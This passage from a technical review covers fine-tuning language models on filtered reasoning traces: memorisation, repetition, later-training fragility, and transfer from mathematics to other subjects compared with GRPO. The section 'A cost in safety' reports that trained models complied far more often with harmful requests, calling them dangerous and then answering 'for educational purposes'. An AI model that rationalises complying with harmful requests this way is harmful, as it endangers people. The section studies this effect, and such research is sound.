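| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | MATH500 | 76.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 53.3% | 46.7% |

The AIME result is the most telling because the Qwen student far outperformed its teacher, GPT-4o, which solved only 16.7% of the problems when given the same prompt. The student probably did not copy the necessary mathematics from GPT-4o. More likely, the traces taught it to use its existing knowledge in longer, self-checking attempts, which fits the elicitation hypothesis. However, Lippmann and Yang did not train a student on GPT-4o traces in its ordinary style, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of style from that of correct worked solutions.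 When they changed the imitations to end in wrong answers, the Llama model's MATH500 score fell from 64.2% to 48.2%. They note that the reasoning before those answers was still correct, and they do not claim that style alone is enough.

Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning can make the content of the traces matter less. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) corrupted GSM8K traces in 360 ways, varying the kind of error, its position, the share of traces affected and whether the error was in the steps, the answer or both. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each version and then trained it with GRPO on the original problems. When every trace was corrupt, the fine-tuned models solved an average of 13.8% of test problems within two attempts, compared with 43.6% after training on valid traces. After GRPO, both figures were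 about 60%.

Even false traces were enough to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. Misra and colleagues fine-tuned it on only eight three-line traces with false sums, such as one that gives 26 as the sum of 655 and 115. After GRPO, it solved 69.3% of the problems, compared with 60.7% for the model first fine-tuned on valid GSM8K traces and 35.0% for one with no fine-tuning. The false traces taught the model how to lay out a trace and an answer, though they could not have taught it arithmetic, and GRPO could then build on that format. Misra and colleagues measured only final answers on problems that take a few steps. They did not test whether rewards can make up for bad traces on long problems, where valid steps made the most difference in iGSM.

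## Does repeating the same traces lead to memorising, and does that do harm?

Training a model on the same traces many times makes it memorise them, often word for word. This usually does little harm to its accuracy on similar problems and can greatly improve it. The clearest harm appears when developers later train the model on other material. Strict filtering leaves fewer traces, so developers often reuse each one for several epochs, or passes through the training set.

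### How a model can memorise a trace and still solve new problems

A model has memorised a trace if, given the problem, it assigns a high probability to each token of that trace. It may still be able to solve the problem in other ways and to solve new problems. Accuracy on the training problems cannot show whether it has these abilities, because a model that only reproduces its training traces would score 100%.

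Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, therefore looked at how models answered each training problem before memorising its trace. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total. The training trace halves 48 to get 24, then adds 48 and 24 to get 72. A model that has not yet memorised this trace might reach 72 in its own words, or it might double 48 instead of halving it and get 144. On some problems, the models found correct solutions of their own before they began copying the training trace, while on others they went straight from wrong answers to copying.

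To measure the difference, Kang and colleagues saved the model after each epoch, sampled answers to every training problem, and calculated the perplexity of each training trace. A perplexity close to 1 means that the model would almost certainly reproduce the trace. They counted a trace as memorised once its perplexity was no higher than a threshold $p$. For one problem, the pre-memorisation train accuracy after epoch $m$ is

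$$\min\left\{\max_{m' \le m}\left(\text{Acc}_{m'} \cdot \mathbb{1}\left[\text{Perp}_{m'} > p\right]\right),\; \text{Acc}_m\right\}$$

$\text{Acc}_{m'}$ is the share of sampled answers that are correct after epoch $m'$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 before the model has memorised the trace and 0 afterwards. The measure is therefore the best accuracy the model reached before memorising the trace, lowered if its current accuracy is worse. Suppose $p$ is 1.5 and a model trains on two problems for three epochs.

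| Epoch | Accuracy, problem A | Perplexity, problem A | Accuracy, problem B | Perplexity, problem B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2.4 | 0% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 75% | 1.8 | 10% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 100% | 1.1 | 100% | 1.1 |

Ordinary training accuracy ends at 100% for both problems. Pre-memorisation accuracy is 75% for problem A and 10% for problem B, which suggests that the model learned to solve A but only learned the text of B.

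Kang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on GSM8K and MATH, varying the learning rate, number of epochs and amount of data. Several Llama models reached almost perfect accuracy on the GSM8K training problems but had very different test scores. Average pre-memorisation accuracy, which measures how well a model answers training problems before it memorises their solutions, was close to test accuracy in all the runs and accounted for 88% to 97% of its variation, depending on the model and dataset.

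These figures slightly overstate the match, because the researchers chose the threshold that best predicted test accuracy. However, a threshold chosen on one to three training runs also worked well for other runs. A simpler reason for the close match is that the test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems. Until a model has memorised the trace for a training problem, that problem is much like a test problem. The measure therefore estimates test accuracy well from training data, but it does not explain why some training runs teach more than others.

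Low pre-memorisation accuracy also identifies individual problems on which the model relies on memorised text. When the researchers made answers begin with "First" or "We know that", openings the training traces did not use, accuracy fell much more on problems where pre-memorisation accuracy was low than on those where it was high. A model that had learned to solve the problems should have been able to continue from either opening.

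### Over-memorisation

In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when training continues after test accuracy has stopped rising. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 synthetic mathematics examples and compared the model after three epochs and after ten. Its accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed, but its perplexity on the reference solutions to the test problems became several times higher. They call this state over-memorisation, in which the model still reaches right answers but gives very low probability to other valid ways of writing the solution.

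| Test | After 3 epochs | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| GSM8K with a harmless preamble, average of four | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Six out-of-distribution test sets, average | 60.2% | 58.1% |

The four preambles, sentences such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together," lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points after three epochs and 4.0 points after ten. With each preamble, the ten-epoch model scored 1.1 to 2.0 points below the three-epoch model. The effect is consistent but small, and it comes from one pair of saved models.

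The out-of-distribution result is weaker. Nearly half of the average drop comes from a set of multiple-choice science questions, where accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Random guessing would score 25%, so both models must often have failed to give a usable answer. On one of the other five sets, the ten-epoch model did better.

Over-memorisation also made the model's attempts more alike. With three or more samples per problem, the ten-epoch model was less likely than the three-epoch model to get at least one right. A similar gap appeared when a process reward model chose the best sample, and raising the temperature did not close it.

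Training for ten epochs need not have this effect. Ruan and colleagues changed the training loss so that a token counts less the more confidently the model already predicts it. A token with a probability of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.8. After ten epochs, the model trained this way scored the same 76.4% on GSM8K, but it scored 60.9% on the out-of-distribution sets, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training. The harm therefore seems to come from continuing to raise probabilities that are already high.

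### The repetition advantage

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a large benefit from repetition. They trained base models on long reasoning traces and gave every model 51,200 updates, with one trace per update. The training sets ranged from 51,200 traces seen once each to 400 traces seen 128 times each. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA. Token accuracy is the share of tokens in the training traces that Olmo3-7B ranked as most likely, given the text before them.

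| Epochs | Traces | Olmo3-7B token accuracy | Olmo3-7B score | Qwen3-8B score | Qwen3-4B score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0% | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 100.0% | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Training Olmo3-7B for 128 epochs on 400 traces beat training it for one epoch on 51,200 traces by 12 to 26 points, depending on the test. The researchers had chosen the learning rate that worked best for the single epoch, so the comparison did not favour repetition. Olmo's gains levelled off once it had memorised its traces almost completely. The Qwen models got worse after reaching that point, and Qwen3-4B lost about four-fifths of its gain, so full memorisation is better treated as a signal to stop training than as a goal.

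Much of the advantage of repetition comes from learning to finish an answer within the length limit. After one epoch, Olmo3-7B completed 31% of its GPQA attempts, and 43% of the completed ones were correct. After 16 epochs on 3,200 traces, it completed 99%, and 41% of those were correct. Overall accuracy tripled, from 13% to 40%, although a completed answer was no more likely to be right. The single-epoch model may have finished mainly on easier questions, in which case the 16-epoch model's reasoning had improved somewhat. Kopiczko and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for the AIME.

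Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition elicits abilities the base model already had, though they leave the cause open. Their experiment with wrong traces fits this explanation, as did earlier ones. When they trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on 400 traces with wrong answers, it scored 40.0% on the 2024 AIME and 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 37.3% and 23.4% when the 400 traces had correct answers.

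These results conflict less with over-memorisation than they seem to. Ruan and colleagues compared two models that could both already finish a solution, and the extra epochs lowered the score by about two points. Kopiczko and colleagues started from a model that usually could not finish, so repetition could improve it much more. New traces still help when the number of epochs is fixed. Olmo3-7B, trained for 16 epochs on traces from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, averaged 26.1% with 400 traces and 35.5% with 1,600. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a larger Qwen model.

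The advantage of repetition may also depend on long, explicit traces. *Zipping the Thought* (2026) compared training for 64 epochs with training for one epoch on the same 6,000 shortened traces. Repetition improved accuracy with one kind of shortening, which the paper calls "composed", and reduced it with another, called "implicit".

### Drilled, once-trained and fresh-solution models

These tests all took place immediately after training, but developers often train a reasoning model again. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, tested whether repetition makes reasoning easier to lose in later training. The starting model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, already solved 94.7% of the test problems, which came from the harder levels of MATH-500. Sheikh sampled its solutions to other problems, kept correct ones and trained the model on them in three ways, each for 140 updates of 32 solutions.

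| Model | Problems | Times it saw each problem | Times it saw each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 579 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Once-trained | 4,480 | 1 | 1 |
| Fresh-solution | 579 | 7.7 | 1 |

The fresh-solution model saw the same problems as the drilled model, in the same order and equally often, but with a different correct solution each time. All three models then trained further on data that did not teach mathematics. The most realistic version was one epoch of 8,544 everyday instructions. Two stress tests used only 20 updates but tripled the learning rate. One used the same kind of instructions, and the other used puzzles with answers but no reasoning, which rewards a model for skipping its reasoning.

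| Model | Before later training | One epoch of instructions | Instruction stress test | Answer-only stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Once-trained | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

To get these scores, Sheikh began each answer with the marker that opens the model's reasoning, which forced every model to reason first. Without the marker, a drop in accuracy could simply mean that a model had stopped reasoning before it answered, which is common after ordinary fine-tuning. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), a Qwen3-8B model's rate of valid reasoning on chemistry questions fell to zero within 700 training steps. After Sheikh's instruction stress test, none of the 9-billion-parameter models started reasoning on its own, but with the marker supplied, all except the drilled one still solved about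 95% of the problems.

The drilled model was trained on the same text repeatedly and on about an eighth as many problems as the once-trained model, so either difference could have made it fragile. The fresh-solution model was trained on the same 579 problems and did not become fragile, so the repeated text was responsible. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) also found that a small number of problems did no harm by itself. With 50 training examples in total, ten problems with five solutions each worked about as well as 50 problems with one each.

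Overconfidence alone does not explain the break. Sheikh trained another model for a single pass on solutions sampled at a low temperature, which favours the base model's most likely tokens. By one measure, this moved the model's output probabilities three-quarters as far from the base model's as drilling did. The model still scored 95.0% and 92.4% after the stress tests.

The damage grew with the number of repetitions. After about three passes over its solutions, the drilled model lost little in either stress test. After five, it lost 9.5 points in the instruction stress test, and after nearly eight it lost 36. The drilled model also lost the most when Sheikh repeated the experiment with new problems, with traces from a stronger teacher, with a larger Qwen model and with a model from NVIDIA. But in the instruction stress test, the 9-billion-parameter models drilled on their own solutions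 lost anywhere from 12.6 to 61.1 points more than once-trained ones, so these results are much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### The role of the adapter

Sheikh trained the models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small adapter. For each weight matrix $W$ that it adapts, the model uses $W + UV$, where $U$ and $V$ are small trainable matrices. In the main experiment, the later training continued the same adapter. A small update then changes the weights by about

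$$U\,\Delta V + \Delta U\,V$$

so the larger $U$ and $V$ already are, the further each update moves the model. Drilling had made $U$ about twice as large as in the once-trained model, and later updates moved the drilled model's weights about 1.6 times as far.

People who download a finished model usually get it with the old adapter already merged into the weights, then train a new adapter or fine-tune the full model. With a new adapter, the drilled model was unharmed by the epoch of instructions, scoring 96.2%. In the instruction stress test it fell to 86.4%, while the once-trained model stayed at 95.1%. Larger updates therefore explain only part of the fragility, and the merged weights also seem somewhat fragile, though this rests on one run. The answer-only stress test ruined all three models when Sheikh used a new adapter, so we can learn little about repetition from it.

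Mixing some of the drilled model's original solutions into the later training also helped. When they made up 2 of the 32 examples in each update, the model kept 91.5% after the instruction stress test instead of 59.3%, and 55.8% after the answer-only stress test instead of 22.5%.

Nobody has yet run the same comparison on models trained to reason through full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. s1 and LIMO were trained this way, for 5 and 15 epochs respectively, so the results may not apply to them.

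### Suppressed reasoning and a new skill

The drilled model could still do mathematics. After the answer-only stress test, about half of its answers stopped within 100 tokens, even though Sheikh had opened the reasoning for it. Adding "Wait" whenever it stopped too early recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. But five updates on a total of 160 correct solutions to new problems raised its accuracy from 22.5% to 92.8%. The same training after the instruction stress test raised accuracy from 59.3% to 93.9%.

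Twenty updates on reasoned answers to general chat questions, with almost no mathematics, also brought accuracy back to 92.3% and 94.0%. The later training had suppressed the model's habit of reasoning to the end but left its underlying ability intact. This fits the elicitation hypothesis, since the original training had not improved accuracy. It had mainly raised the share of answers preceded by reasoning from 39% to 100%.

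The outcome was different when the traces taught something new. Sheikh chose the task of multiplying two five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens. The base model solved 0.2% of problems within that limit but 75% in a small check that allowed 8,192 tokens, so it had some idea how to multiply but lacked a compact written method. A program wrote the training solutions, and the later training was 60 updates on everyday instructions.

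| Model | Before later training | After later training | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 37.9% | 26.6% | 11.3 |
| Fresh-solution | 58.1% | 38.7% | 19.4 |
| Once-trained | 66.3% | 50.8% | 15.5 |

Here, repeating the same solutions harmed learning. The fresh-solution model beat the drilled one by 20.2 points on the same problems, and the once-trained model scored a further 8.2 points higher because it had more problems. But fresh solutions did not make the new method last. In the later training, the fresh-solution model lost the most and the drilled model the least, though the drilled model had learned less to begin with. Each model lost between 23% and 33% of what it had learned, and the instruction stress test left all three below 0.5%.

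### Keeping one solution per problem

If an outcome filter keeps one correct trace per problem and a student trains on those traces for many epochs, the student is in the same position as the drilled model. A test straight after training may not reveal any problem. Yuan and colleagues found that keeping duplicate solutions made little difference to accuracy, but they did not train their models further, so they would have missed any later loss of accuracy.

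A developer can avoid the repetition by keeping several correct traces per problem and using a different one in each epoch. Collecting them takes few attempts when the model usually succeeds. In Sheikh's experiment, the model found eight different correct solutions to 577 of the 579 problems within 24 attempts per problem. If a model solves a problem only 5% of the time, collecting eight correct traces takes about 160 attempts.

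Keeping several traces per problem also limits the damage from traces that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. If the only trace kept for simplifying 16/64 cancels the 6s, the student trains on that trick in every epoch and never on a sound solution. If 28% of a problem's correct-answer traces are flawed, as in the earlier example of a hard numeric problem, the chance that eight independently sampled ones are all flawed is less than 1 in 20,000.

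The solutions in Sheikh's experiment only had to differ as text, so many may have followed the same method. Choosing solutions that follow different methods can also help when reinforcement learning comes next. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, used fixed text rules to label the steps in each correct solution and describe their order. From the same pool, they selected one set of solutions with very different descriptions and another with similar ones. They fine-tuned a model on each set, then gave both models the same reinforcement learning.

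Even when one model had written every solution, the student trained on the varied set did better. Its pass@8, averaged over ten mathematics tests, was 3.4 to 6.2 points higher, depending on the size of the sets. The likely reason is that varied solutions gave GRPO more groups with mixed results to learn from. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of such a mixed group among $G$ attempts is

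$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that eight attempts include both correct and incorrect answers is about 8%. If it solves the problem 10% of the time, the chance is 57%. Training on varied solutions may raise the success rate on more hard problems, making these mixed groups more likely. Before reinforcement learning, another model produced mixed groups on 35 of 64 problems after training on varied solutions, compared with 30 after training on similar ones. That difference is too small to show whether this explanation is right.

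The similar solutions all came from one dense cluster, so they were an unusually narrow comparison set and may have covered fewer kinds of problem. But on three public collections of traces, Zhang and colleagues' method also gave better average results after reinforcement learning than choosing traces at random. A filter that always keeps the shortest or most typical correct solution would tend to remove variety among the solutions.

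## Do the gains carry over to other kinds of problem?

Training on filtered mathematics traces can also make a model better at programming, science and planning. The gains are most reliable when the traces include the full thinking, the training lasts long enough and the model already knows a lot. Researchers who trained on short answers or stopped early often found that supervised fine-tuning helped only on familiar problems and damaged other abilities, while reinforcement learning had neither problem. Much of this difference comes from the data rather than the training method, which has been the focus of the dispute since 2025.

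### A card game with a changed rule

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts images as well as text, on two tasks and then tested it with one rule changed. In the first task, a card game, the model had to make 24 from the values of four playing cards, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time.

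In a hand with an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, the training rule counts the king as 10, so 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 makes 24. The new rule counts the king as 13, so (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 makes 24. A model that had only learned to write 10 for a king would still use 10, which is wrong under the new rule.

In the second task, the model followed written directions through real city streets. It trained with compass directions, such as "northeast", and the test required relative ones, such as "slightly right".

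The researchers ran an initial round of SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows scores under the changed rules. For navigation, the score is the share of correct moves.

| Task | Starting checkpoint | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
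| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The pattern was the same when the images changed instead of the rules. After training on black suits, the model's success rate with red suits rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with reinforcement learning and fell to 13.7% with SFT. Before training on routes in New York, the model completed three of 18 new routes around the world. It completed 14 after reinforcement learning and two after SFT.

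The starting checkpoint already made 80.8% of moves correctly under the new rule, which used relative directions, and further SFT reduced this to 1.3%. Choosing at random among the six permitted actions would give about 17%, so a score of 1.3% suggests that the model was answering in a way the new rule did not allow.

Reinforcement learning's gains in the card game were small and depended on letting the model revise its answers. The model could try again after feedback, and a hand counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Success under the new rule rose by 0.5 points after training with one attempt per hand, and by 6 points after training with ten. The example prompt that Chu and colleagues print for the new rule contradicts itself, since one line gives new values for the face cards and a later line says they count as 10. If the real prompts had the same error, the test would have been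 harder for both methods.

The experiment provides little evidence about training on reasoning traces, because the SFT examples contained none. Each answer listed the cards, their values and a finished formula, but not the steps taken to find it. The researchers also tried SFT on examples whose prompts included failed attempts and feedback, and the model still got worse under the new rule. They concluded that memorising comes from SFT itself rather than from its data, but the answers in those examples were still short.

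Reinforcement learning also depended on SFT. When the researchers skipped SFT, the model produced rambling responses and every run failed. After too much SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rule.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared SFT and reinforcement learning using real reasoning traces. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems alone. For SFT, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote the traces, with or without long thinking, and an outcome filter kept those with correct answers. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers.

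| Test | Before training | SFT with thinking | SFT without thinking | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 16.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 23.5% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 35.0% | 40.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 41.4% | 70.0% |

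The gains from SFT with thinking carried over to science and planning, but the training lowered the programming score. SFT differed most clearly from GRPO on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions, where SFT made the model lose abilities it already had.

Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published models and found the same advantage for reinforcement learning. They summarised each model with a transferability index, which divides the average relative gain on one group of tests by the average relative gain in mathematics:

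$$\text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{G_g}{G_{\text{math}}}, \qquad G_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n_g} \left(\frac{\text{after}_i}{\text{before}_i} - 1\right)$$

$G_g$ is the average relative gain on the $n_g$ tests in group $g$, and $\text{before}_i$ and $\text{after}_i$ are the scores on test $i$ before and after training. The index can mislead, so the separate scores are a better guide. For the four other reasoning tests in the table, SFT without thinking has an index of 741.5 and GRPO only 79.6, although GRPO scored higher on three of the four. The index for SFT without thinking is so high because this training improved mathematics very little, which makes the denominator small, and because its rise from 10.7% to 69.3% in planning counts as a gain of nearly 550%.

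The researchers suggest that SFT does more damage because it changes the model more, but the size of the change does not explain the damage. They measured how far the model's average internal state moved during training. On mathematics questions, the shift was 19.2 for SFT with thinking and 8.5 for GRPO, but on tasks that need little reasoning, where the scores differed most, the shifts were almost equal (38.2 and 36.9).

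### The dip and recovery

Ren, Wang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that such experiments often stop training too soon. They trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems, each with one correct trace from Qwen3-32B, for eight epochs of 80 updates each. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Updates | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Average length on GPQA-Diamond, tokens |
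|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 24.3% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
| 80 | 48.3% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 160 | 55.3% | 48.2% | 51.7% | 61.7% | 14,100 |
| 320 | 61.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 65.9% | 10,000 |
| 640 | 66.0% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

Scores outside mathematics fell sharply at first, then recovered and passed their starting level. A researcher who stopped after one epoch would have found a large gain in mathematics, small gains in programming and science, and a loss in following instructions. With a lower learning rate, the model scored 34.4% in programming and 40.5% in following instructions after one epoch, both below the base model's scores. Huan and colleagues found similar losses.

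Unfinished answers probably explain at least part of the dip. Answers averaged 23,300 tokens and the limit was 32,768, so many attempts must have come close to the limit or reached it. Kopiczko and colleagues found that learning to finish explained much of the benefit of repetition, and it may also explain much of the recovery here. Learning to finish is less likely to explain the gains beyond the starting level, because the base model's answers averaged only 1,000 tokens and so rarely hit the limit.

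Training also changed how the model explored. After one epoch, wrong answers to the science questions contained phrases such as "wait" and "reconsider" about 27 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 12 for right answers. By the end of training, the rates had fallen to 10 for wrong answers and 9 for right ones. The model seems to have first copied the habit of changing course, then learned to control it.

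Ren and colleagues saw similar patterns with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and with several other base models, but recovery was not always complete. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B improved from 36.3% to 54.7% on AIME 2024, while its instruction score fell from 55.2% to 42.3%. Scores fell again, even in mathematics, when the researchers doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and extended training to 16 epochs.

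### Countdown and the thinking text

The content of the traces mattered as much as the length of training. Ren and colleagues compared training on four sets of about 20,000 examples, for eight epochs each. The first was the mathematics set described above. The second kept the same problems and final written solutions but removed the thinking before them. The third, the NuminaMath set, had the same problems with human-written solutions, which were short and sometimes skipped steps. The fourth contained Qwen3-32B's long traces for Countdown, the game of combining given numbers to reach a target.

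| Training data | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with thinking | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics without thinking | 82.4% | 17.0% | 40.3% | 69.1% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath | 74.8% | 14.0% | 20.4% | 59.0% | 52.8% |
| Countdown with thinking | 91.5% | 41.7% | 43.8% | 65.4% | 61.3% |

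MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Training on NuminaMath lowered four of the five scores by about 3 points or more, and earlier studies that found poor generalisation from SFT often used this dataset. Ren and colleagues blame the quality of NuminaMath's solutions. But people wrote those solutions, while a Qwen model wrote the others, so the gap may partly reflect how closely each set matched the style of the model being trained.

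The Countdown result is the best evidence here against memorised solution paths. Countdown traces contain only simple arithmetic, with no geometry, algebra or probability, so the student model cannot memorise a solution to a competition problem from them. Yet training on them raised the AIME 2024 score from 14.7% to 41.7%, while training on 20,000 worked solutions to real mathematics problems, without the reasoning that led to them, raised it only to 17.0%. If the student had mainly been memorising solution paths, the worked solutions should have helped more than the Countdown traces.

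In both Countdown and competition problems, the solver tries a combination, compares the result with the target, goes back when it fails and checks the answer before stopping. The Qwen model could apply those habits to mathematics it already knew. Longer attempts may account for some of the gain, since its AIME attempts had averaged only 3,900 tokens before training. Length alone is unlikely to explain the gain, though, because Li, Cao and colleagues found that training on long traces made of steps from unrelated problems left a student model worse than before.

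Gains also carried over from programming to mathematics. Ren and colleagues trained the same model on 20,480 long programming traces, and its AIME 2024 score rose to 60.3%, not far below the 66.0% it reached with mathematics traces. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it scored 66.9% with programming traces and 55.1% with mathematics traces. The student models therefore learned some skills that were specific to the subject of the traces and some that were general.

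### Smaller models copied the length

The same mathematics traces helped smaller models much less. Qwen3-1.7B's scores fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH500 and from 5.7% to 5.0% on AIME 2024. Its AIME attempts grew from 7,100 to 29,900 tokens, close to the limit, while the 14-billion-parameter model's attempts settled at about 16,600 tokens.

On one number theory problem, the small model found the right candidates early but then wrote dozens of times that it should check 17, 53 and 71, until it ran out of tokens. It had learned to announce a check without carrying one out. The larger model checked each candidate, confirmed the result in a second way and stopped.

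The researchers then compared the probabilities that the two trained models gave to each token in 11 long training traces. The larger model gave clearly higher probabilities to words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which often mark a conclusion or a change of approach. This suggests that learning when to change course was harder for the small model than learning how to do the next calculation. But the researchers ranked words by how often this gap appeared, which favours words that are common in any trace.

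They are also too harsh in describing the small model's gains as marginal or negative on every test. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 22.0% to 33.7%, and its score on a test of recognising false statements rose from 41.8% to 59.4%.

### A cost in safety

The tendency to persist with a problem also carried over to requests that a model should refuse. Ren and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter model 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge its replies. The base model complied fully with 20.0% of them. It complied with 23.3% after training on mathematics solutions without the thinking, and with 53.7% after training on the same solutions with the thinking included.

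The trained model often wrote that a request was dangerous, justified answering as "for educational purposes" and then answered. Several such phrases appeared together in 6.3% of the base model's replies, 31.0% after training without thinking and 67.3% after training with thinking. Longer replies have more room for these phrases, so the counts may exaggerate the change in reasoning, but the rise in harmful answers does not depend on these counts. An outcome filter on mathematics problems cannot detect this effect, because every training trace is harmless and ends in a correct answer.

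### Giving SFT as many rollouts as reinforcement learning

Ren and colleagues also trained the base model with GRPO on the same problems for 640 updates. The resulting model scored 19.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 66.0% for SFT. They do not claim that this makes SFT better in general, and the same base model had reached 55.7% in Huan and colleagues' GRPO run. SFT also had the advantage of traces from a larger teacher. A fair comparison has to control for both the source of the traces and the number the model sees.

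Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B and about 17,000 mathematics problems. GRPO generated eight rollouts per problem, whereas SFT usually uses one correct trace. The researchers therefore built SFT sets that matched GRPO in different ways:

1. One correct trace for each problem that had one, about 15,000 in total.
2. One correct trace for each problem that the model had solved at least once during GRPO, about 10,000.
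3. As many correct traces for each problem as GRPO had produced, 39,623.
4. As many traces of both kinds, which added 98,641 with wrong answers, for a total of 138,264.

The traces came from the stronger Qwen3-14B and from the model that GRPO had just trained. The table gives average scores on 12 tests outside mathematics, including science, planning and Chinese examination questions.

| Training | Traces from Qwen3-14B | Traces from the GRPO-trained model |
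|---|---|---|
| SFT, one correct trace per problem | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| SFT, all rollouts matched | 36.7 | 43.7 |

The base model scored 33.8 and the GRPO-trained model 43.8. SFT came close to GRPO when it matched only the correct rollouts, and equalled it when it also matched the wrong ones. In mathematics, one trace per problem was enough for SFT to equal GRPO.

SFT matched GRPO only when it trained on traces from the GRPO-trained model, so it still relied on reinforcement learning to find them. With the stronger teacher's traces, it stayed 7 points behind. The match is good evidence that the SFT loss does not by itself prevent generalisation, but it does not show that SFT could replace reinforcement learning.

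Hou and colleagues also report that SFT can do better than GRPO. SFT on a mixture of 90% traces from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B scored 44.4, which is 0.6 points above GRPO. But that lead is about one standard error, and each method had only one training run. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 against 42.5 for GRPO. These results support only the claim that SFT can match GRPO.

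Part of the gap that the larger sets closed may have come from answer format. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B trace per problem, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing among ten options would score 10%, so it must often have failed to give an answer that the test program could read. MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+ account for about 70% of the gap between that model and the GRPO-trained one. The gap is much smaller on the other ten tests, where the SFT model averages 41.7 and the GRPO-trained model 44.7, compared with 37.5 for the base model.

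### Wrong, repeated and unsolved

The wrong rollouts probably helped because they contained valid steps, as in earlier experiments on traces with wrong answers. Two Qwen models rated the working in 10,000 of them from each source as correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases. When Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 wrong rollouts with new correct ones, the score was 43.4, compared with 43.7 before. The extra traces seem to have helped because there were more of them, whether or not their answers were right, but the swap replaced only a tenth of the wrong ones.

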